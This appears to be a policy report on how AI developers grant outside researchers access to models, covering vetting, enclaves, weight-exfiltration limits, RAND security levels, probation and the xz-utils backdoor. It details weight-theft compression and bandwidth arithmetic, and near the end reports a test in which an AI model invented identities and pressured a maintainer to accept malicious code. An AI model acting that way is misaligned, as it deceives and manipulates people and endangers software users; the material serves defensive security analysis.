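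Terms can also constrain honest researchers. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need written approval before they publish. The contract excerpts OpenAI has released treat even the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, although one lifts the restriction after two years for anything that is not a trade secret. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but readers of an approved assessment cannot see what the review removed.

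### Decision and appeal

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, which is enough to check documents but hardly enough to talk to an applicant's former colleagues. Its target for Red Team applications is two weeks, though high demand has slowed those decisions. It sets no target for the Specialized tier, where it reviews each organisation in depth with the US government. An organisation that applies for a higher tier can use a lower tier for which it qualifies while it waits.

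Rejected applicants often learn very little. Anthropic receives thousands of applications for research credit each month and does not reply to the applicants it turns down. Applicants to its separate AI for Science programme agree to accept decisions that Anthropic makes "in its sole discretion". Applicants rejected from the cybersecurity scheme can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

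OpenAI lets researchers appeal if it has suspended their accounts over safety research. But when someone fails the identity check for Daybreak, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule or explain the decision. Both appeals and support requests go to the company that made the decision.

Withholding the reasons for a rejection helps security, because an explanation would tell an impostor what to fix. But it also leaves an honest applicant unable to correct a mistake. A company could reduce this problem by telling applicants which requirement they failed without revealing how it tested them.

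### Vetting a person or accrediting an institution

A company can vet every user itself, or it can accredit an institution that chooses its own users and takes responsibility for them. Organisations in Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme can add staff without a new application. The Red Team tier allows up to 75 people and the Specialized tier up to 25, all from the team named in the application. Similarly, in Anthropic's support for scientists, a verified principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a laboratory) can add the laboratory's other researchers.

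An institution sees its staff at work, so it knows things about them that an outsider can't learn from a passport and a list of publications. It can also discipline them. OpenAI's biology terms build on this oversight by requiring a channel for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The lack of such oversight is presumably also why individuals can enter only the lowest tier of either company's cybersecurity scheme.

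One approval covers many people, which is a weakness. Suppose each member of a team has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the access, a figure invented for illustration. In a team of 75, the chance that at least one member misuses it is about 7 per cent. Good supervision should lower that chance, but the company mostly relies on the institution's assurance that the supervision is good.

Accreditation also suits some applicants better than others. It works well for a hospital or a security firm, but less well for a critic with no employer, or for an academic whose university has a large contract with the developer and would rather not upset it.

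### The Five Safes

National statistics offices have decades of experience in giving outside researchers confidential records about people and businesses. Many use the Five Safes, a framework that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. It divides the decision into five questions:

- Safe people: can the researchers be trusted to use the data properly, and do they know how?
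- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe settings: does the place where they work prevent unauthorised use?
- Safe data: how much could the records reveal about an individual?
- Safe outputs: could the published results identify anyone?

In Britain, a researcher who wants accreditation must have suitable qualifications or experience, take a course, pass a test and sign a declaration. A panel considers the project separately. The researcher then works in a secure environment, on records without names or addresses, and trained staff check the results before release. Unlawfully disclosing personal information can lead to prison.

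Vetting is only one of these five defences, so it doesn't have to catch every dishonest researcher. One who passed would still struggle to take the records out. The course also covers a danger that background checks miss, which is that an honest researcher may publish a table so detailed that readers can recognise someone in it.

The AI companies' trusted access schemes rely more on vetting people and projects, because users receive answers on their own computers and may already have a dangerous answer by the time monitoring flags it. The remaining safeguards provide some of the protection that safe outputs would. Anthropic, for instance, prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier. The Five Safes fit research on a model's internals better, because a developer can keep the activations on its own machines and check results before releasing them.

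### Why most rejected applicants are honest

Malicious applicants are probably rare, so screening can reject many more honest applicants than malicious ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people apply and 5 of them are malicious. If screening stops 80 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the honest ones, it rejects 4 malicious applicants and about 100 honest ones.

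| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 4 | about 100 | about 104 |
| Admitted | 1 | about 895 | about 896 |

About 96 per cent of the rejected applicants are honest. The screening is still useful because it reduces the share of malicious people from 1 in 200 applicants to about 1 in 900 of those admitted. But a rejection is very weak evidence against any one person, and a company would be wrong to treat rejected applicants as suspects.

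Whether the screening is worthwhile depends on how much damage the access could allow. It turns away about 25 honest people for each malicious one it stops. If each lost project were worth $2,000, the screening would pay for itself only if a malicious applicant would otherwise cause more than about $50,000 of damage, before counting the cost of the checks. Someone who steals the weights of a leading model could easily cause more than that. Giving someone credit for a model that anyone can use adds almost no danger, so strict security checks for a credit programme have little point beyond preventing fraud.

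The company can also reject fewer honest applicants by using the first screening to decide who needs a closer look. A reviewer would then study 104 applications instead of 1,000. If the review reduced wrongful rejections to 1 per cent of honest applicants and still caught the same four malicious ones, the company would reject about 10 honest people instead of 100.

Letting people reapply helps honest applicants, but it also gives malicious ones more chances to get in. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about two-thirds of malicious applicants would get in within five tries. Fewer would get in if the company recognised them and remembered why it had rejected them. This is a good reason to check identity, even though an identity check reveals nothing about intentions.

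The real error rates of vetting are very hard to measure. A company may never discover that someone it admitted was malicious, and the people it rejected get no chance to prove they were honest. It could learn something about these errors by giving a few borderline applicants low-risk access and watching how they use it.

### Bias in selection

Wrongful rejections probably affect some groups of applicants more than others. OpenAI encourages early-stage researchers to apply for credit and is especially interested in those with few resources, yet its rules exclude anyone not affiliated with an institution. For its AI for Science programme, Anthropic looks for teams that have credentials and are affiliated with a research institution. Existing customers can also have an advantage. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was for select institutions that had service agreements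 with the company.

There is a fair argument for considering affiliation, since an institution can supervise people and answer for them. Past publications are harder to defend as a test of trust, and they partly reflect past access. Academics interviewed by Bucknall and Trager often chose projects based on which models they could use, so researchers who lacked access before will tend to have fewer publications when they apply.

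A more serious criticism is that developers choose their own critics. Anthropic supports research on topics it considers a high priority and may reject an application for any reason. Its usage policy still applies to researchers in its credit programme, so Anthropic may take action against the accounts of those who try to break a model's safeguards. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption for them. Anthropic encourages others who study jailbreaks to apply to its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws.

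Anthropic has some reason to trust people its staff know, but doing so favours researchers who get on well with the company. This matters less for public models, since a hostile researcher can usually buy access and write about them. It matters most for exemptions, unreleased models and model internals, which researchers can get only with the developer's permission.

Defenders of company-run vetting have three main replies. The first is that companies can publish their criteria, as Anthropic does in detail for its cybersecurity scheme. Applicants can then see what evidence they need, and outsiders can argue that a requirement is unreasonable. But Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval, so published criteria limit its discretion only a little.

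Another option is to find institutional sponsors for unaffiliated applicants. A university laboratory could take responsibility for an independent researcher and apply on their behalf. This would help newcomers who know someone willing to vouch for them, but it would do less for critics whom established institutions find troublesome.

The remaining option is to let an outside panel choose the researchers. This answers the criticism most directly, because it takes the choice away from the company that the research might embarrass. The panel could still favour famous universities if its members came from them, and it would need enough confidential information to judge the risks. A workable division would let the panel judge the merit of each proposal and let the developer veto proposals on security grounds, provided it justified each veto to the panel in writing.

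## Giving access while keeping control of the weights

A careless or dishonest researcher will sometimes pass vetting, so an organisation also needs to limit what any researcher can take away. It does this through the technical route it uses to give access. The table lists six routes, ordered roughly from most to least control for the model's owner.

| Route | Research it permits | What leaves the owner's machines | Can the owner end access? |
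|---|---|---|---|
| Query interface | Tests of behaviour | Replies | Yes, at once |
| Interface with token probabilities or fine-tuning | Measures of the model's confidence, effects of further training | Replies and probabilities | Yes, and it can delete the fine-tuned copy |
| Remote execution | Probes, and experiments that read or change activations | The results of each experiment | Yes, by refusing further jobs |
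| Trusted execution environment | Tests whose code both sides have approved, including secret tests | The agreed result, and encrypted weights if the machine is elsewhere | Yes, if it hosts the machine or withholds approval for further runs |
| Work on the owner's premises | Almost anything, including open-ended exploration | Approved files, and whatever the researcher remembers | Yes, but the researcher keeps the knowledge |
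| Gated download | Anything | The weights | No, it can only block further downloads |

Ending access stops only future use, so the owner should also consider how useful the material that has already left its systems would be to someone else.

### Interfaces and remote execution

With a query interface, the owner can record every prompt, limit how many a researcher sends, and cancel a login within minutes. These controls matter because unauthorised people sometimes get hold of logins. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of AI companies, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Someone with a stolen login to a query interface can use the model but does not get a copy of it.

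A model's replies can still reveal a little about its weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, cite earlier work that used a model's API to recover its exact final layer, which is a small part of a large model. They also note that distilled copies usually perform much worse than the original.

Some interfaces also let researchers submit fine-tuning data. Researchers can then study, for example, how easily further training removes a model's safeguards, while the altered copy stays on the owner's machines.

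Research on activations needs a different route. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes NNsight, a programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs experiments written with NNsight. A researcher might want to set some activations in one layer to zero and see how the next token changes. NNsight turns this experiment into a graph of the operations and how data passes between them. The researcher can run the graph locally or, by changing one setting, send it to NDIF. There, each group of processors holds a slice of the model's weights and receives the whole graph. The service runs the experiment, gathers the results and stores them for the researcher to collect.

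Researchers can use NDIF to read and change activations, compute gradients and run training loops. It serves open models, so its main benefit is that researchers don't have to buy the expensive hardware that large models need.

A proprietary laboratory could use the same design, but it would have to check the results, because an experiment that can read the weights could also return them. A list of operations should be easier to check than an ordinary program, and the laboratory could reject any list that returns weights directly. Someone might still steal the weights gradually, through thousands of results that each look harmless, so the laboratory would also need to limit the total data each researcher receives.

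### How a trusted execution environment works

On all these routes, the developer can see the researcher's prompts or code. This is a problem for an evaluator with a secret test, since the developer could train the model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The evaluator could avoid this by running the test on its own copy of the weights, but then the developer would have to trust the evaluator not to leak them.

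A trusted execution environment, also called an enclave, lets each side keep its secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how one works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signatures. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who controls the computer, or even removes its memory, gets only encrypted data.

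An evaluation in an enclave then has five steps:

1. Measuring the code. As each layer of software loads, the layer before it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. Attestation. The chip signs a report containing these fingerprints. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they expect. Each also supplies a random number for the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
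3. Releasing the key. The report includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. Each side uses this to set up an encrypted channel that only the enclave can read. The developer can now send the weights, or the key to an encrypted copy of them, and the evaluator can send the test.
4. Computing. The enclave decrypts both and runs only the code that both sides have approved.
5. Filtering the output. The approved code determines what leaves the enclave, such as a single score, and who receives it. When the enclave shuts down, the chip destroys the memory key.

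Attestation shows which code is running but not whether the code is safe. If both sides approved a program that prints the weights, the enclave would print them. Each side therefore needs to inspect the other's code, which may also be secret. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code if software can confirm that the hidden parts use only approved operations. Adding two arrays of numbers would be allowed, for instance, because it can't send anything outside the enclave.

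Both sides also have to trust the hardware. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, point to several known kinds of attack on enclaves, including side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as how long a computation takes. They note that an auditor could make a result harder to fake by repeating the test on chips from several manufacturers, but a flaw in any one of the chips could then expose the secrets. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that attestation is only as good as the list of expected fingerprints, which has to be up to date.

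### Pilots of secure evaluation

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, describes an early test it carried out in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The test ran GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. The model and the data were already public, so the test could show that the parts of the system worked together, but not that Anthropic or the institute would trust it with confidential weights or data.

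Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype the following year and published its costs. They ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on three kinds of test, using 500 prompts for each. Their enclave did not support graphics processors, so they ran the model on CPUs.

| | Enclave on ordinary processors | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
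| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

At these rates, a test that needed a million tokens would cost $58 and take more than six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and less than an hour and a half on the graphics processor. The same test would cost about $26 on the same number of ordinary processor cores without an enclave, so switching from the graphics processor raises the price more than twentyfold, and adding the enclave slightly more than doubles it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave with graphics processors could bring the total overhead down to about five times. Limited memory also forced them to store the weights at lower precision, which probably explains part of the drop in accuracy. It also means that an auditor would be testing a slightly different model from the one the developer sells.

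Google DeepMind announced the first pilot with real secrets on both sides in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that evaluators could not see the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. One evaluator, the AI auditing non-profit AVERI, used prompts that no model had ever processed, from a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts about harmful content in the local context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that the model's replies were also hidden from Google DeepMind.

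Trask and colleagues, who ran the pilot, do not give the model's size or the cost of the test. The overhead they quote, less than 5 per cent, comes from a 2023 post by the chipmaker Nvidia, not their own measurements. The model ran on a single Nvidia graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of these processors, and Trask and colleagues leave enclaves that span many machines to future work.

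The pilot also fell short of the full design. Google could not replace all its proprietary code with open-source code in time, so the evaluators could not have every part inspected or checked against the list of approved operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied partly on Google to confirm that it could not see their prompts. They still had much better protection than an ordinary API gives.

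The evaluators also had only black-box access, because the enclave returned the model's replies but no information about its internals. An enclave could in principle run probes on activations and return the scores, which would meet many of the needs described earlier. Both sides would then have more code to review, and Trask and colleagues already consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and hopes to use the results in voluntary standards, which might save later evaluators from negotiating everything from scratch.

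Hardware is another obstacle. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support enclaves in late 2025. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs consider two ways of protecting a model on specialised chips. The chip can support an enclave itself, or connect to one on an ordinary processor.

### Working on the owner's premises

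An enclave suits a fixed test, because both sides approve the code before it runs. It is awkward for exploratory research, in which researchers use each result to choose the next experiment. It is usually easier for them to work on the owner's hardware, in its offices or on a laptop it has issued, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. They can examine activations, change the experiment within minutes and ask the engineers what a strange result means. The owner can keep the weights on machines that don't allow copying and inspect any file before it leaves.

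The owner cannot inspect what the researcher remembers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI companies might protect their methods, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The experts consulted for the paper thought that leaks through people were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Many of these leaks are accidents, such as an employee saying too much at a conference. The main remedy the paper proposes is compartmentalisation, or giving each person only part of the information. A visiting researcher could, for example, have full access to one model's activations but not to the team's planning documents or general chat channels. However, a researcher who knows less about how the company trained the model is more likely to misinterpret the results.

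### Limits on outgoing data

An owner can also limit how much data leaves its computers, whichever route the researcher uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. This holds however clever the attack is, provided the limit covers every way data can leave. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses such limits.

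The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave:

time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ bits per second

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring it out takes about 9 days at 10 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

The longer a theft takes, the more time the owner has to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this by assuming a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is *p* and the theft takes *T* days, the thief escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

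Brown and colleagues also found that thieves can compress the weights much more than developers normally do, because a thief doesn't need the compressed model to run well and can repair the damage later with fine-tuning. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it on about 0.01 per cent as much data as its developers had used. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test was then only 1.6 per cent lower than the original's.

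The table applies both findings to the model with a trillion weights, using an invented detection rate of 1 per cent a day.

| Bits per weight | Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy | Chance of escaping detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 91% |
| 8 | 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 39% |
| 1.15 | 10 megabits a second | 1.3 days | 99% |
| 1.15 | 1 megabit a second | 13 days | 87% |

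Compression removes much of the protection in this example, though it may not work as well on a model this large. Brown and colleagues suggest that large models might compress even further, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not on a test of a restored model. An owner should still set its limit by the smallest useful copy, which may be much smaller than the stored file.

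Serving legitimate users also means sending data out. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives 10 pages a day, or 5,000 words (about 30 kilobytes). A hundred million such users would receive 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the whole model. A limit on total outgoing data would be almost useless for a service of that size, so the owner has to look for weights hidden in the replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request and checking users' identities. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing replies. Text usually compresses better than weights do, so the owner could set a tighter limit without reducing what users receive.

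A server used only for research can have a much lower limit. At 1 megabit a second, it could send nearly 11 gigabytes a day, far more than most experiments need if they return only scores. Raw activations are much larger. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, at two bytes each, a single token produces about 1.3 megabytes. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 1.3 gigabytes, which would take almost three hours to download. Strict limits work best when the researcher's code runs beside the model and reduces the activations to a small result before sending it.

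Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. They also don't prevent distillation or the misuse of a dangerous reply, because ordinary replies are enough for both. They don't protect training methods either. A page describing a new technique takes up about 3 kilobytes and could leave in a fraction of a second at even the lowest limit above, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a conversation can be enough to reveal a method.

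### Controls and security levels

Hurel and colleagues list technical controls for the different risks of outside access and make the developer responsible for all of them. The list below leaves out their procedural and contractual measures.

| Risk | Technical controls |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarks in outputs, trusted execution environments for access to weights, confidential inference systems, environments that block exports |
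| Capability reconstruction | Compartmentalised systems, noise added to data to hide individual records, interfaces limited to the agreed task |
| Jailbreak | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment, restricted access to the parts of training that use human feedback |
| Weaponisation | Different levels of access according to clearance or the scope of the evaluation |
| Accidental exposure | Trusted execution environments, tools that detect and block data leaks, secure places to handle data |
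| Credential compromise | A second proof of identity at login, physical security keys, least privilege |
| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically |

The list does not show how strong an attacker each control could stop. For that, many developers refer to a framework by the American research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts, including staff from leading AI companies and national security officials. RAND's report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a company at level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, and level 5 is for a company that is a priority target for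 a nation state.

Outside researchers who work within a company's systems are in much the same position as insiders, so level 3 seems a sensible minimum for granting that access. RAND's measures at this level include an interface that lets people use the weights without copying them. The trusted execution environments and export blocks in the list above serve the same purpose. The framework covers only theft of the weights, so a company could reach a high level and still be vulnerable to tampering.

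Developers say little about which RAND security level they have reached. Google DeepMind says it meets level 2, and its safety framework recommends up to level 4 for some more capable future models. OpenAI says its security measures reduce the risks sufficiently, but does not name a level. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk estimated that most leading laboratories were between levels 2 and 3, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about level 3. These are outsiders' estimates, and a laboratory has good reason not to publish the details needed to check them.

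### Gated downloads

Vetting alone did not keep LLaMA's weights secret. Meta approved each recipient of the 2023 model individually, but someone soon put the weights on a public file-sharing network. People who download a file from such a network usually also share it with others, so there is no central copy to delete. Meta could ask individual websites to remove the files, but it could not recall the copies people already had. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

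Better vetting might have delayed the leak but probably would not have prevented it, because it takes only one recipient to leak the weights. If each recipient has the 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse assumed earlier for each member of a team, the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 recipients is about 63 per cent.

Brown and colleagues favour another defence, a forensic watermark hidden in the weights, which they found needs few resources and is reasonably hard to remove. It can help an owner show where a stolen model came from. An owner who gave each recipient a differently marked copy might also be able to identify who leaked it. This could deter researchers who would lose their jobs or face legal action if caught, but it would not recover the leaked weights.

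Gated downloads are still common on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The owner of a model turns on the gate and can add terms and questions. Anyone who wants the files has to log in, accept the terms and share their username and email address with the owner. The owner can review each request or let the site approve requests automatically. The owner can also see who has access and remove people, which stops them from downloading the files again through the site.

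Gated access mainly checks that someone controls an account and has agreed to the terms. Even an owner who reviews every request often has little more than a name, an email address and a few unverified answers to go on. Someone the owner rejects may still get the files from an approved user, or from a copy that another user has uploaded under a different name.

A gate is still useful when secrecy is not the aim. It gives the owner a list of users to contact about any fault the owner finds, which is one reason Apertus has one. It also provides evidence that a user accepted the licence, and users' answers show the owner who wants the model and why. For weights that would be dangerous if misused, the owner needs a route that keeps them on machines it controls or inside an enclave.

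## Probation, promotion and withdrawal of access

An organisation that keeps its weights and training systems on machines it controls can end a researcher's access at any time. It can therefore start with probationary access instead of settling everything when the researcher applies.

### From the first task to the last login

In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to the most advanced models and described access decisions as ad hoc. But many of the necessary steps are already familiar from cybersecurity, and an organisation can combine them into one procedure. It could use this procedure when, for example, an outside researcher wants to improve the code that selects documents for a training run.

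1. The researcher starts with a narrow task, such as fixing one known fault in a separate copy of the code. They can propose the change but can't put it into the real pipeline.
2. A member of the organisation reviews all the work, reading every line and running the code before accepting it.
3. The researcher has to pass a written test for promotion, which the organisation sets before probation begins. It might require ten accepted changes over three months, two of them similar to the work that wider access would allow.
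4. After promotion, one reviewer still checks routine changes. A second has to approve sensitive steps, such as changing the training data, weakening a safety filter or giving somebody else access.
5. Every permission has an expiry date, perhaps 90 days away, and ends automatically.
6. To renew a permission, the researcher shows what they used it for and why they still need it.
7. When the work ends, the organisation goes through a list of every login, key, group membership and device, and cancels or collects them all.

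These numbers are only examples, and a project whose mistakes are easy to reverse could use looser ones. In either case, the organisation should write the promotion test in advance, which makes it harder to promote someone because they are pleasant or because other people are impatient.

### Evidence for each decision

The decisions in this procedure need different kinds of evidence.

| Decision | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
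|---|---|---|
| Start probation | A verified identity and a task the organisation wants done | A general wish to help |
| Widen access | Reviewed work similar to what the new access allows, and a task that needs it | Time served, number of tasks, pressure from strangers |
| Renew access | Logs of recent use for the agreed purpose | A lack of complaints |
| Restore access after a suspension | A known cause and a tested repair | An apology, or the passing of time |

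It matters how similar a researcher's past work is to what they would do with more access, because correcting 50 spelling mistakes shows very little about how someone would handle training data. Other people's opinions of the researcher can also help, especially if the organisation has a sound way to combine many of them into a score, but it should first check that those people are real.

A good record does not justify promotion unless the researcher also needs more access. Wider access adds no value if none of the researcher's tasks require it, and it adds some risk even if the researcher is certainly honest, because a thief could steal their login. Money, public credit or a reference would be a safer reward for good work than extra permissions.

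METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over about a year before the company announced employee-like access for METR's team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR needed the wider access to assess risks that Anthropic can't fully describe in public. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), while the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest.

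### What a clean record proves

Suppose a newcomer is malicious with probability *p*, and a malicious newcomer has a chance *q* of giving themselves away in each reviewed task. They get through *n* tasks undetected with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, while an honest newcomer always gets through. The chance that someone with *n* clean tasks is malicious is then:

p(1 − q)^n / (p(1 − q)^n + 1 − p)

In an invented example, *p* is 1 per cent, *q* is 5 per cent and there are 50 tasks. Of 100,000 newcomers, 1,000 are malicious. About 77 of them get through all 50 tasks, as do the 99,000 honest newcomers, so about 0.08 per cent of those who get through, or 1 in 1,300, are malicious.

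This improvement depends entirely on *q*. If an attacker behaves perfectly until promotion, *q* is zero and the chance stays at 1 per cent however long the record is.

| Chance of exposure in each task | After 10 clean tasks | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.61% | 0.14% |
| 5% | 0.60% | 0.08% | Under 0.001% |

In practice, some malicious newcomers will be careless and others patient. If half of them have a *q* of 5 per cent and half have a *q* of zero, 50 clean tasks reduce the chance that a newcomer is malicious only to 0.54 per cent, and a longer record can never bring it below 0.5 per cent. By then, more than nine in ten of the remaining attackers are patient. Probation is good at removing careless attackers, but the patient ones who remain are probably more dangerous.

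The value of *q* also depends on the reviewers, because it is the chance that a malicious person tries something in a given task multiplied by the chance that someone notices. If reviewers checked only one task in five, a *q* of 5 per cent would fall to 1 per cent, and 50 clean tasks would prove much less. Reviewers can also miss problems in the work they do check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises.

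A narrow first task lowers *q* further, because a person who can do little harm has little reason to try. Safe probation always has this drawback. Stricter reviewers could raise *q*, but they would also suspect more honest people. If they wrongly expelled an honest contributor in 2 per cent of tasks, nearly two-thirds of honest contributors would be gone after 50 tasks. The chance that a remaining contributor was malicious would then be about 0.21 per cent, compared with 0.08 per cent if reviewers made no such mistakes.

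A clean record can't rule out a patient attacker, who would wait until after promotion to act, so review and limited permissions have to continue after promotion. Neither protection requires the organisation to work out who is malicious. Suppose a promoted contributor could cause $10 million of damage and there is a 1 per cent chance that they are malicious. The expected loss is $100,000. If reviewers stop four attacks in five, it falls to $20,000. If limited permissions also cut the possible damage to $1 million, it falls to $2,000.

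### The xz-utils backdoor

The best-documented failure of earned trust involves xz-utils, a set of free programs for compressing files that many versions of the Linux operating system include. Lasse Collin, who led the design of the xz file format in the 2000s, maintained the programs as an unpaid hobby.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first contribution from someone using the name Jia Tan to 29 October 2021. That contribution was harmless, and the changes Tan made over the next months still look fine in hindsight. Tan did not attack until February 2024, after almost 28 months as a diligent and effective contributor.

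Tan's record in another project was more doubtful. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* quotes Ars Technica as reporting that the first known contribution from Tan's username, made in 2021, replaced code with a version long known to be less secure. Nobody noticed at the time. A check of Tan's earlier work might have found something that a review of the xz contributions could not.

In April 2022 someone calling himself Jigar Kumar began complaining that Tan's changes were taking too long to be merged, although Collin had already accepted four. A second stranger, Dennis Ens, joined in in May. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and reminded them that the project was unpaid. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand it over to someone else. By the end of June, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

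Collin was tired, and most of the people who pressed him probably never existed. Many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports a widespread belief that someone created the accounts to pressure him, which would make this a small Sybil attack on his judgement.

Tan then gained control of one part of the project after another:

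- In November 2022, Collin set up a shared address for bug reports, which went to both of them.
- By 30 December 2022, Tan could change the code directly. As co-maintainer, Tan needed nobody's approval, as The Intercept (2024) noted.
- In March 2023, Tan published a release for the first time and arranged to receive the reports from Google's automated fault-finding service.
- In January 2024, Tan moved the project's website to a service under Tan's control.

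Tan could now change the program, distribute it and be among the first to hear if anyone found a fault. On 23 February 2024 Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers, and released it the next day. Test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux, soon included it. When Fedora's developers began seeing errors in March, Tan supplied a misleading fix and a revised backdoor.

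Andres Freund, a developer outside the project, found the backdoor while looking into unusually slow logins. He warned Debian and other Linux developers privately on 28 March and the public a day later. Nobody had been auditing Tan, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote in the title of his account that the attack "got caught by chance".

Tan would probably have passed a promotion test based on record and need, because Tan's record was long and Collin clearly needed help. More review after promotion would have been a better defence, as would separating the power to change the code from the power to release it. But both measures need a second trustworthy person with time to spare, and Tan was supposed to be that person. Collin's own checking also had limits. Five days after Tan added the backdoor, another change disabled a security feature through a tiny error. The project's records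 list Collin as the person who entered that change, and he probably missed the error.

A project in that position could refuse to promote anyone under pressure and accept slower releases. Larger organisations have less excuse, because they can pay for a second reviewer. The attacker in this case did more than two years of useful work first. Nobody knows how common such patient attackers are, because others may remain undetected.

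AI may also make this kind of pressure easier to apply. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a 2026 cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, invented online identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code, which the maintainer rejected.

### Expiry, renewal and removal

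Honest researchers also leave accounts open when a project ends. To prevent this, Hurel and colleagues combine automatic expiry with regular checks on who has access, an end-of-project checklist, and a search for dormant accounts. They make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for these further steps. The contract should also set an end date and require the evaluator to destroy any data it holds.

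Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate a set of security incidents in 2026 has an end date of this kind. It gave METR access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension. An evaluator might worry that a developer could use the deadline to cut short an awkward inquiry.

Renewal can also reveal mistakes in the original approval. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and re-examined them. It flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use, and each one had to pass a new check before returning to training. The environments were software, and some were merely broken, so the figure can't be applied to people, but it suggests that an old approval is weak evidence that something is still safe.

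The final removal of access has to cover everything the person could control. Cancelling Tan's right to change the xz code would have left Tan in charge of the website, which Collin had to take back by deleting an internet address record. Hurel and colleagues consider access to computing infrastructure the hardest kind to detect and revoke, presumably because someone who controls a machine can create new ways into it. Automated accounts are also easy to forget, because no resignation prompts anyone to remove them. As part of a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access (access that stays on between tasks) to systems containing model weights or customer data.

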